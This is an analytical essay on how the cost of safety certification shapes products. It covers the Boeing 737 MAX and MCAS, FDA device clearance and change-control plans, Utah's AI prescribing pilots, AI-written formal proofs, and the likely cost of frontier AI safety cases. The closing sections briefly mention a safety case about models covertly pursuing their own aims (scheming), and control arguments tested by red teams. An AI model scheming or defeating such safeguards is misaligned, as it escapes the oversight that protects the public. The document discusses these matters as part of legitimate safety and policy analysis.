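Regulators could also narrow the gap by requiring more of Level 2 systems. Europe already does this, and Tesla spent 18 months on a system that still needs a driver. A maker facing that much work either way may find the extra evidence for Level 3 more worthwhile than it would in America, where Level 2 needs no approval.

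## The cost of changing an approved product

Approval generally covers a fixed design, so a maker who improves the product may have to show again that it is safe enough. In Europe, even a change that made Tesla's driving software stricter about speed limits went through the Dutch vehicle authority. Suppose a better sensor costs $100,000 to develop and would bring in $300,000. The maker will add it if the new safety evidence costs $100,000, but will keep the old sensor if the evidence costs $250,000.

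Modifying an old design can be cheaper than certifying a better new one. A modified product needs evidence mainly for what has changed, while a new product needs evidence for everything. The modified product may also be exempt from some newer rules, and customers may already have staff trained to use it. All of these advantages influenced the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Why Boeing modified the 737

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft. After American Airlines warned in 2011 that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft, Boeing decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design the FAA had first certified in 1967.

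*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Transportation Committee, cites an analyst's estimate that new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion. Those figures cover all development, so assurance accounts for only part of the difference. Boeing also believed it had no time to develop a new aircraft.

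Boeing applied for an amended type certificate, which extends an existing approval to a changed design. The FAA has a rule to stop manufacturers from using such amendments to avoid newer safety standards indefinitely. According to the Department of Transportation, the agency wrote it because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing approved ones. An applicant making a significant change must show that the change and the areas it affects meet the latest standards. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) says the applicant does not have to recertify the whole product.

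The applicant can still keep to an older standard for areas the change does not affect, or where complying with the newer one would not materially improve safety or would be impractical.

Boeing's paperwork listed 201 significant changes from the previous 737, and the FAA agreed that the MAX was a significant change overall. Boeing still obtained an exception for crew alerting. Most airliners newly certified since the 1980s have a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. In a 2012 presentation, Boeing staff planned to argue that the cost of complying was out of proportion to the safety benefit, and proposed asking the finance department how to structure their "cost story". The FAA accepted the argument, and the MAX kept most of the older alerts.

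### The penalty for simulator training

Boeing promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training. The FAA grades the training for such a move from Level A to Level E, a scale unrelated to the criticality levels for software. Boeing wanted Level B, which pilots can complete on a computer.

In December 2011, almost five years before the FAA provisionally decided on training, Boeing agreed in a contract with Southwest Airlines to pay $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. It also agreed to cover extra training costs if the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training. The House Transportation Committee staff estimated Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million. That total appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy, and without them it would be about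 $280 million.

The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the penalty would have equaled 7 to 8% of those earnings. A shortage of simulators might have cost Boeing more. In early 2020 American Airlines had one MAX simulator for 4,200 737 pilots. If two pilots shared each two-hour session and the simulator ran 20 hours a day, training them all would have taken seven months. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned in 2015 that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers.

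### How these pressures affected the software

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

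In 2013 Boeing employees recorded a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed. In 2016 the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual and training materials.

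In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about this.

A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. In both cases MCAS kept pushing the nose down because of faulty sensor data. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

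### What the investigations established

The Southwest contract, the meeting notes and the simulator result are well documented, mostly in Boeing's records. They show that Boeing had a financial reason to avoid simulator training and that employees considered certification and training costs when deciding how to describe MCAS.

The House staff concluded that it was difficult to know whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone. Boeing says it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and called it new. That can be true even if the regulators never understood the system, because separate groups received the information in fragments. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not examine it closely.

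The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found that the aircraft's certification had followed the rule on changed products. The rule's process worked for individual changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects, how systems worked together, or how pilots would respond. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the rule and still miss a dangerous interaction.

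Investigators disagreed about whether a new type certificate would have prevented the crashes. A range of experts consistently told a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary that a new certificate would not have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". The House staff said only that a new certificate might have helped identify the risks. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the House committee's Republicans called the staff report "partisan".

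A new certificate would have made the crew-alerting exception harder to justify, although better alerts might not have saved either flight. A new aircraft with room for larger engines might not have needed MCAS. By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, more than twice the estimated saving from modifying the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft.

### What Congress changed

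Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, describes several provisions that address the problems with the MAX:

- Manufacturers of large aircraft may not offer rebates or other financial incentives tied to pilot training.
- Applicants must assess the safety of the system for each significant change, using realistic pilot response times.
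- The FAA must evaluate changes as part of the whole aircraft, and limit the use of amended certificates for new systems that could cause hazardous or catastrophic failures.
- New type certificates for large aeroplanes require a modern crew-alerting system.

Congress also told the FAA to develop objective criteria for when a change requires a new certificate, with rulemaking and guidance due by the end of 2022, but that work is still going on. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2026), an advisory group chartered in 2024, produced an addendum to its recommendations in July 2026. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026) requires the committee to propose how to distinguish "significant" changes from the "substantial" ones that need a new certificate.

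The FAA was also told to consider a time limit on amending old certificates. Aviation Week's *FAA's Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds* reports that a study by Mitre, a research organisation, found "no clear safety benefit" in such a limit.

Closer scrutiny of changes discourages manufacturers from repeatedly modifying an old design, but it can also delay improvements. The FAA (2026) approved the smaller MAX-7 in August after almost a decade of review. Making new designs cheaper to certify would reduce the advantage of old ones without delaying improvements. In June 2026 the FAA proposed changes to its standards for large aircraft that it expects to make it cheaper and faster to certify both new and changed products.

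### Medical devices based on earlier devices

The 510(k) process also rewards resemblance to an older product, known as the "predicate". *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) explains that this process is faster and cheaper than a De Novo request. Small differences can add up along a chain of predicates. If an implant is followed by ten generations, each 5% stiffer than its predicate, the last is 63% stiffer than the original.

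Tracing these chains takes a lot of work. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* started with 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 and followed 771 links through 477 meshes. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* warns that a new device may inherit a flaw from its predicate, and cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices refer to a predicate that has been recalled. Some of those devices may be safe, because a recall can be for a manufacturing fault or a label problem that the new maker does not copy.

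There seems to be no good public estimate of whether devices at the end of long chains are recalled more often. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 197 of 3,194 devices cleared through 510(k), or 6.2%, had been recalled, but that figure does not separate long chains from short ones. Researchers would need to compare devices of similar types and ages. A long chain may mean that design changes have accumulated, but also that makers have had decades to learn how the technology fails. Rogers found that reclassification was safer for older technologies, which is a reason not to assume that long chains are dangerous.

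### Approving changes in advance

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. If the device needs changes, the FDA generally requires another submission. This approach suits a metal implant better than software whose maker wants to retrain it on new data.

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve some changes before the maker carries them out. The current recommendations are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The process works as follows:

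1. The maker lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on data from more hospitals.
2. It writes a protocol that sets out how it will develop and test each change, and what results the updated device must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the planned changes.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. When the maker later carries out a listed change, it follows the protocol. If the update passes, the maker can release it without another submission.

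A change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not permit a maker to add new intended uses, replace the model without restriction or let it keep learning on its own.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The update was made under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. Its developers put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that performance had not worsened for particular groups of patients. The maker still had to pay for this evidence, but it avoided the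 cost and delay of a new submission.

Few makers have used this option. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. The researchers called this a possible "missed opportunity" and could not identify the barriers, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience alone does not seem to explain the low uptake.

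Timing may be part of the reason, since the FDA did not issue its first final guidance on these plans until December 2024. Some makers may also not plan any updates, or may not know early enough what they will want to change. The last problem could be especially serious for generative AI, although the FDA pointed its advisers on therapy chatbots to these plans, according to TechInformed.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider defined it in advance, but the Act does not say how detailed that definition must be.

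Cheaper changes could make devices safer as well as more capable. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices in which about 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Makers may therefore need to correct faults soon after approval, and a plan could let them make some of those corrections sooner.

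### One release a year or twelve

The more often a maker updates a product, the more its assurance cost depends on the price of each change. If *K* is the cost of the original approval, *n* the number of updates a year, *T* the product's life in years and *c* the cost of assuring each update, then:

$$\text{total assurance cost} = K + nTc$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the original approval costs $10 million, each update costs $500,000 to assure, and the product lasts five years. The table compares two ways of reducing the total. In the last row, the maker spends $1 million on a change plan that reduces the cost of assuring each update to $50,000.

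| Five-year assurance cost | One release a year | Twelve releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| No savings | $12.5m | $40m |
| Original approval at half price | $7.5m | $35m |
| Change plan | $11.25m | $14m |

A cheaper original approval saves the most for the maker with one release a year, but the maker with twelve saves far more from cheaper changes. Without a plan, monthly updates add $30 million to the cost of certification, which makes the uncertified channel much more attractive. Developers of frontier models could face the same problem, since they may release several versions a year.

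A maker can also save money by combining improvements into fewer releases, but users then wait longer for them. With *n* evenly spaced releases, the average wait is 1/(2*n*) years. If a year's improvements are worth *B* dollars for every year that users have them, the combined annual cost of assurance and waiting is:

$$nc + \frac{B}{2n}$$

This cost is lowest when *n*, the number of releases a year, equals √(*B*/2*c*). If *B* is $4 million and each update costs $500,000 to assure, the best choice is two releases a year. At $50,000 per update, it is about six. Expensive approval therefore leads to fewer, larger releases, in which more changes can interact. The international reviewers of the 737 MAX found that the rule on changed products dealt poorly with those interactions.

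## Ways to make assurance cheaper

A regulator can make certification cheaper by asking for less evidence, or by helping developers produce the same evidence for less money. The FDA asked for less evidence when it moved hospital beds to Class I, as did the FAA when it approved the G5 without a TSO authorization and widened the light-sport category under MOSAIC. Under a predetermined change control plan, developers still do the testing but avoid repeated submissions.

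Requiring less evidence and making evidence cheaper both lower *K* in the choice model, so both should attract some developers to certification. In the total-harm calculation, however, requiring less evidence may let more dangerous products through, while making it cheaper leaves the risk in the certified channel unchanged. Some reforms, such as dropping a test that duplicates another, are hard to classify. A reasonable way to decide is to check whether anyone will know less afterwards about how often the product fails.

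### Reusing evidence

Suppose the evidence for a component costs $6 million, and showing that it works safely inside a particular product costs another $1 million. Five makers would spend $35 million in total if each started from scratch, but $11 million if they shared the component's evidence.

Safety cases can work this way if they are modular. The component's case states what the component guarantees and under what conditions, and each product's case shows that those conditions hold. seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls what other software can do), has unusually good evidence. In August 2026 the verification company Proofcraft (2026) announced a proof that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors stops one application from learning information without authorisation. Together with earlier proofs, this establishes that an attack on a non-critical application cannot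 spread to a critical one. A carmaker could use that isolation to make separate safety arguments for the entertainment system and the brakes.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, so public money paid for evidence that many manufacturers can use. But the proof depends on listed assumptions, and each manufacturer still has to check that they hold for its product. The proof also covers only one type of processor, so Proofcraft needed new proofs for Arm, and finished the main ones in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

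*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) explored the same idea for AI models. It considered whether a hypothetical robot maker using a frontier model could rely on Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. The robot maker would still have to write a safety case for its own product, but it could add safeguards to the robot where the model's case was weak. The product-level case matters because danger can arise from interactions, as it did between the sensors, software and pilots of the 737 MAX.

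Shared standards save money by settling in advance which tests count. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* summarizes a proposed agreement with industry that would put more money into common standards and a scheme for accrediting test laboratories. The agreement would also extend the FDA's cooperation with foreign regulators, including trials of a common application template.

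Recognition lets one authority's approval replace another's assessment, as the Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance system did in other European countries. But every country that recognizes an approval also accepts the first authority's mistakes, and applicants have a reason to start with the most lenient authority. The first applicant also bears most of the cost.

### Lower fees for small applicants

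The FDA charges companies to review their applications, but gives a discount to businesses with gross receipts or sales of $100 million or less. The table uses fees for October 2026 to September 2027 from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

| Application | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | $21,490 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 | $143,265 |
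| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | $477,549 |

As of 2021, a small business could file its first application for premarket approval free of charge, according to *Turning Neural Prosthetics Into Viable Products*.

These savings are tiny beside the cost of developing a high-risk device. *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US* (Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues, 2022) puts average spending on a novel Class III treatment device at $54 million, in 2018 dollars. The FDA review stage accounted for $1.9 million of that, or 3%. The main clinical trial cost $31 million, with an average of 565 patients at about $54,000 each. The small-business discount would pay for about nine of those patients.

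Sertkaya and colleagues estimated a cost of $522 million per successful device, including the cost of failed projects and financing. The review stage accounted for 0.5% of that total. The estimate's 95% interval runs from $205 million to $3.4 billion, but the fee is a small part of the total anywhere in that range.

A short delay can cancel the discount. By the time the discount applies, the average company has spent about $52 million. At the 10.4% annual cost of capital that Sertkaya and colleagues assumed, each month of waiting costs roughly $450,000, almost as much as the discount saves.

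Fee relief matters more to a company with a simple device and little revenue, which must also pay $13,785 a year to register its premises. The FDA can already waive that charge for small businesses that prove financial hardship, and the proposed agreement would let qualifying American firms skip the proof. Many applicants could benefit, since small businesses submitted 51% of 510(k)s and 81% of De Novo requests in the 2025 financial year. Larger applicants cover much of the cost through the standard fees, and foreign firms would pay more under the proposal.

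Stern's finding on formal guidance suggests that early advice may help a start-up more than a discount would. The proposed agreement would let applicants opt for written answers to narrow follow-up questions within 45 days.

### Expanding use in stages

A regulator can also allow a product to be used by a few people under close supervision, then allow wider use as evidence accumulates. The developer earns revenue earlier and collects evidence from real use, instead of paying for all of it before the first sale.

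Utah's Office of AI Policy can temporarily change how a rule applies to one AI product during a supervised trial. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign the agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce says the trials last 12 months and that an agreement is not an endorsement of the technology.

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI can issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews the AI's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The service starts at $4.99 a month, so the company has good reason to want physicians to do a smaller share of the work.

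If the first 100 cases are all free of errors, the formula for failure-free trials gives an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate, with 95% confidence. After 500 error-free cases, the limit is about 0.6%. The table shows how likely the reviewers would be to see at least one case of a problem, assuming they recognise it.

| True rate of the problem | Chance of seeing it in 100 patients | Chance of seeing it in 500 patients |
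|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would therefore almost certainly go undetected in both supervised stages. If the service later treated 100,000 people, about ten would be harmed.

Reviewers will also miss some errors. If they catch only four in five, 500 clean cases count as only 400, and the limit rises to 0.75%. A physician who reviews a decision on the day it was made cannot see a reaction that appears weeks later, so the state would also need to follow up with patients.

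The weekly sample gives an estimate of the error rate but catches few of the errors. Suppose the service treats 200 patients a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and one decision in 1,000 is wrong. The physician would find about one error a year, and about nine others would reach patients undetected.

These limits may be tolerable for Nolla because the pilot covers only topical treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*), and the wrong acne cream will usually do little damage. Most of the protection comes from this restriction, since 500 cases could not justify the same freedom to prescribe a drug whose rare side effects can kill.

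A regulator can also keep the possible damage at each stage roughly constant by letting the total number of patients grow fivefold each time. After 100 cases without an error, the error rate could still be 3%, which would mean 12 errors among the next 400 patients. After 500 such cases, it could still be 0.6%, which would mean 12 errors among the next 2,000 patients but 600 among the next 100,000. This approach requires reviewers to keep checking every case, whereas Utah's pilot moves to sampling after the 500th patient.

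An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Checking each class separately is sensible, because good results with one kind of drug are weak evidence about another. Still, 250 renewals without an error rule out only error rates above 1.2%. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

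In staged schemes like these, the company usually pays for the supervision, but early patients bear more of the risk. The scheme can also fail if nobody is willing to stop it. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* says the state plans to present the pilot's data to legislators. They may be reluctant to withdraw a cheap service over a harm too rare for the pilot to have measured.

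### Proofs written by machines

Formal verification replaces testing with a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. It used to be far too expensive for most software. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. That is about two lines of code per person per working day, which is below the slowest Eurocontrol rate for Level A software, even though the Eurocontrol rates cover the whole development effort.

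Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The researchers started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to look for crashes, and turned each test's expected result into a formal statement about the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of each statement, and a separate program, Rocq, checked it.

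EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points into the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee applies to single-threaded programs on a RISC-V processor and assumes a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. It does not rule out other bugs, so a library that passes could still return the wrong answer.

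The work took a few weeks. Even if all 15 people named on Anthropic's post had worked full time for six weeks, their labor would total only about two person-years, not counting computing or earlier work on the tools. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4 needed, and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs during the work.

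The comparison with seL4 overstates the newer project's advantage, because the seL4 proofs show that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much harder than showing that it never crashes. Claude did prove one result of the harder kind, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows its published specification. The cost has fallen, but dividing 20 person-years by 123 libraries does not show by how much.

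Most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering the whole execution of one x86 Linux program, which the team believes is the first such proof. The project combines frontier models with expert human guidance.

Proofs suit automation unusually well. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. But no program can reject a plausible but incomplete list of an aircraft's hazards. If AI makes such documents cheap to write, much of the cost may move to reviewing them.

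Someone also has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck becomes specifying the right property and modelling the system correctly. They work for a company that sells verification, but the seL4 assumptions and Anthropic's list of conditions support their point. Anthropic's researchers reduced the work of specification by reusing tests that other people had written.

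A proof about conventional code can show that a computer runs a neural network without crashing, but not that the network will recognise a child in the road or give safe advice to a suicidal user. This is because nobody can write those requirements as precise statements about pixels or words. Engineers can prove some narrow numerical properties of small networks, but these are much weaker than a guarantee of good judgement in unfamiliar situations.

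Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) suggests that formal methods could guarantee limits on what AI systems can do. For example, engineers could prove that the software controlling an insulin pump never delivers more than a set dose, whatever the network recommends. This would protect the patient from a massive overdose, but the network could still choose the wrong dose below the limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the value of such evidence depends on how closely the verified model matches the real system.

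### Who gets the savings

Cheaper assurance brings products back to the certified channel only if *K* falls far enough. In the earlier example, with the market at three-quarters of its original size, the developer returns to certification once *K* drops from $10 million to below $9 million. With the market at half its original size, *K* has to drop below $6 million. A $500,000 fee discount would change neither decision, but automation that removed half the assurance work would change both.

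Rogers's results suggest that developers respond to lower costs. In those cases the FDA had reduced the evidence it required, but a developer choosing a channel should respond in much the same way if cheaper evidence saved it the same amount.

Regulators may offset some of the saving by asking for more evidence. Suppose the price of each piece of evidence halves. If the regulator asks for 40% more evidence, the developer's total cost still falls by 30%. If it asks for twice as much, the cost stays the same and no product returns to the market, although the public gets better evidence. If it asks for three times as much, the cost rises by half and more developers leave.

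Customers may raise their expectations before regulators do. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026), from a firm that sells such audits, says formal methods are becoming more common as AI tools get better at them. Kleppmann expects AI to lower the price of proof but also increase the need for it, since people will want assurance about code that no human wrote.

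The prospect of stricter requirements may discourage developers from looking for ways to save on testing. A company that spends $2 million on a tool to halve its testing costs gains nothing if the regulator responds by doubling the tests. The regulator could promise to keep the standard unchanged for several years, so that companies have time to recover what they spent on better methods. During that time, it would forgo some extra evidence that had become cheap to produce.

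## What a safety case for a frontier AI model would cost

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to get a full safety case accepted before releasing a model, so there is no record of what companies pay to comply with such a rule. To estimate the cost, an analyst has to work out what the case would contain, how much of the necessary work developers already do, and how long it would delay a release.

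### What the developer would have to argue

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their example, the objective is to keep the annual chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope covers a model that anyone with a free account can use. It also limits how far the model can improve, through better prompting, new tools or extra training, before the developer has to prepare a new case.

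The developer could not afford enough testing to confirm that objective directly. By the formula for failure-free trials, it would need about 30 million years of use without such an event. The safety case therefore has to argue why the event is so unlikely, and Buhl and colleagues list four kinds of argument it could use.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model is not capable enough to cause serious harm | Tests for dangerous abilities, and forecasts of how far users could improve it |
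| Control | Safeguards would prevent serious harm | Attempts by skilled people to break the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause serious harm but reliably does not | Its behaviour, its training and its internal workings |
| Deference | Other AI systems have verified that the model is safe | Reasons to trust those systems |

Developers have the most experience with inability arguments, which use tests they already run to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. These arguments stop working once a model acquires that ability. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its risk policy. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards hold or that the model can be trusted. Buhl and colleagues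 found no well-established methods for showing either.

Evidence about safeguards is expensive partly because a failed attack proves little on its own. Developers use red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. AISI notes that if a red team fails, the developer still needs reasons to believe that the team was capable and had a strong incentive to succeed.

### Objections from safety engineers

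Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that research on frontier safety cases has borrowed an established method but left out much of its substance. Researchers mostly try to justify a finished model at release. In aerospace, the argument that an engine is safe rests largely on decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of it. For an AI model, such decisions might include changing the training to limit what the model learns about biological weapons, or rejecting a design that performs better but whose reasoning is harder to read.

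They also found a sketch of a safety case that attached evidence directly to the claim that a model posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence was enough. Holloway and Graydon found much the same gap in the guidance for aircraft software, but regulators there could at least point to decades of experience in service, which frontier developers don't have.

Acting on this criticism would move spending earlier. A developer would have to identify hazards before training and record its reasons for each major decision, even on projects it later abandoned. In return, it might discover a problem before paying for a full training run.

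Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with the system. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could turn these arguments into something like fixed standards for models that are no longer at the frontier, and note that following specific rules is often cheaper for developers than writing a safety case. The saving could matter a lot to smaller companies, which are more likely to build such models.

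### What developers have to produce now

A safety framework is a company-wide policy that states which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A model report describes one model's risks and safeguards. Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case must also justify the policy itself, by showing why a model that stays below the company's thresholds is safe enough to release.

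| Source of the requirement | What the developer must produce | Full safety case? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A report on each model's risks and safeguards, before it goes on the market | No, but the closest to one |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework that the developer must follow, disclosures and incident reports | No |
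| OpenAI's stated position | Structured safety documents before frontier training continues | An aim for the future |

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, according to a statement from the safety chapter's chairs reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office its model report before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. CSET says regulators will treat adherence to the code as evidence of compliance, which reduces the company's administrative burden.

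*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but that no California law sets a standard a frontier model must meet before release. Another law, SB 813, creates a system of government-approved auditors that developers can choose to use. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on compulsory independent verification, due that November. If California made verification compulsory, developers would have to pay for outside assessors.

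New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law and let New York's Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk says the heaviest duties fall on large developers. Illinois has also passed a law based on transparency and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends that approach as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

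Some companies' own policies go further in places. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The proposal applies during training, which partly addresses the complaint that developers start too late. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues.

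Even separate transparency rules create some paperwork. OpenAI now maintains two overlapping policies. The older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, while the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet California's law and the EU code. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the newer one depends on legal thresholds for computing power.

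### Itemising the direct cost

Buhl and colleagues divide the cost of a safety case into risk management and documentation, but do not estimate either. A developer pays for extra risk management only if its existing work does not meet the case's requirements. Documentation adds a cost even if the developer already does everything else well, although templates and shared standards can reduce that cost.

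Any estimate therefore needs a baseline, as does the claim that DO-178C adds 20 to 40% to software costs. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the third draft of the EU code with what leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. This kind of comparison helps separate the cost of a rule from the cost of work that companies would do anyway. But an estimate for the EU code, SB 53 or the RAISE Act would still leave out part of the cost of a full safety case, because none of them requires one.

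The table shows how a safety case might cost $20 million. All the figures are invented and are based on a cost of $600,000 per person per year.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 20 people for three months, plus $2m of computing | $5m |
| Building and attacking safeguards | 30 people for four months | $6m |
| Outside assessors | 20 people for four months | $4m |
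| Writing, record-keeping and internal review | 10 people for six months | $3m |
| Monitoring and updates in the first year | 3 people for a year, plus $0.2m of computing | $2m |

A safety case would cost an additional $9 million for a company that already tests its models and builds these safeguards, or $5 million if the company also employs outside assessors.

The figure for safeguards is probably the least reliable. If known techniques are good enough, a company can estimate how many people it needs to apply them. If they aren't, the company has to fund research that may fail, and it might not finish that research any sooner with twice as many people.

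A $20 million safety case would cost 2% as much as a $1 billion project but twice as much as a $10 million one. Buhl and colleagues think developers could afford a safety case because only a handful of well-funded companies build frontier models, though they are unsure whether that will last. A $10 million project might be a start-up's modified version of an existing model, and a compulsory safety case would end it unless the start-up could reuse most of the original developer's evidence.

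Safety cases also cost the regulator money. Buhl and colleagues expect it to need specialists to review each case individually, which is harder than checking compliance with a specific rule. If the regulator can't hire enough specialists, developers will wait longer for reviews.

### When delay costs more than the work

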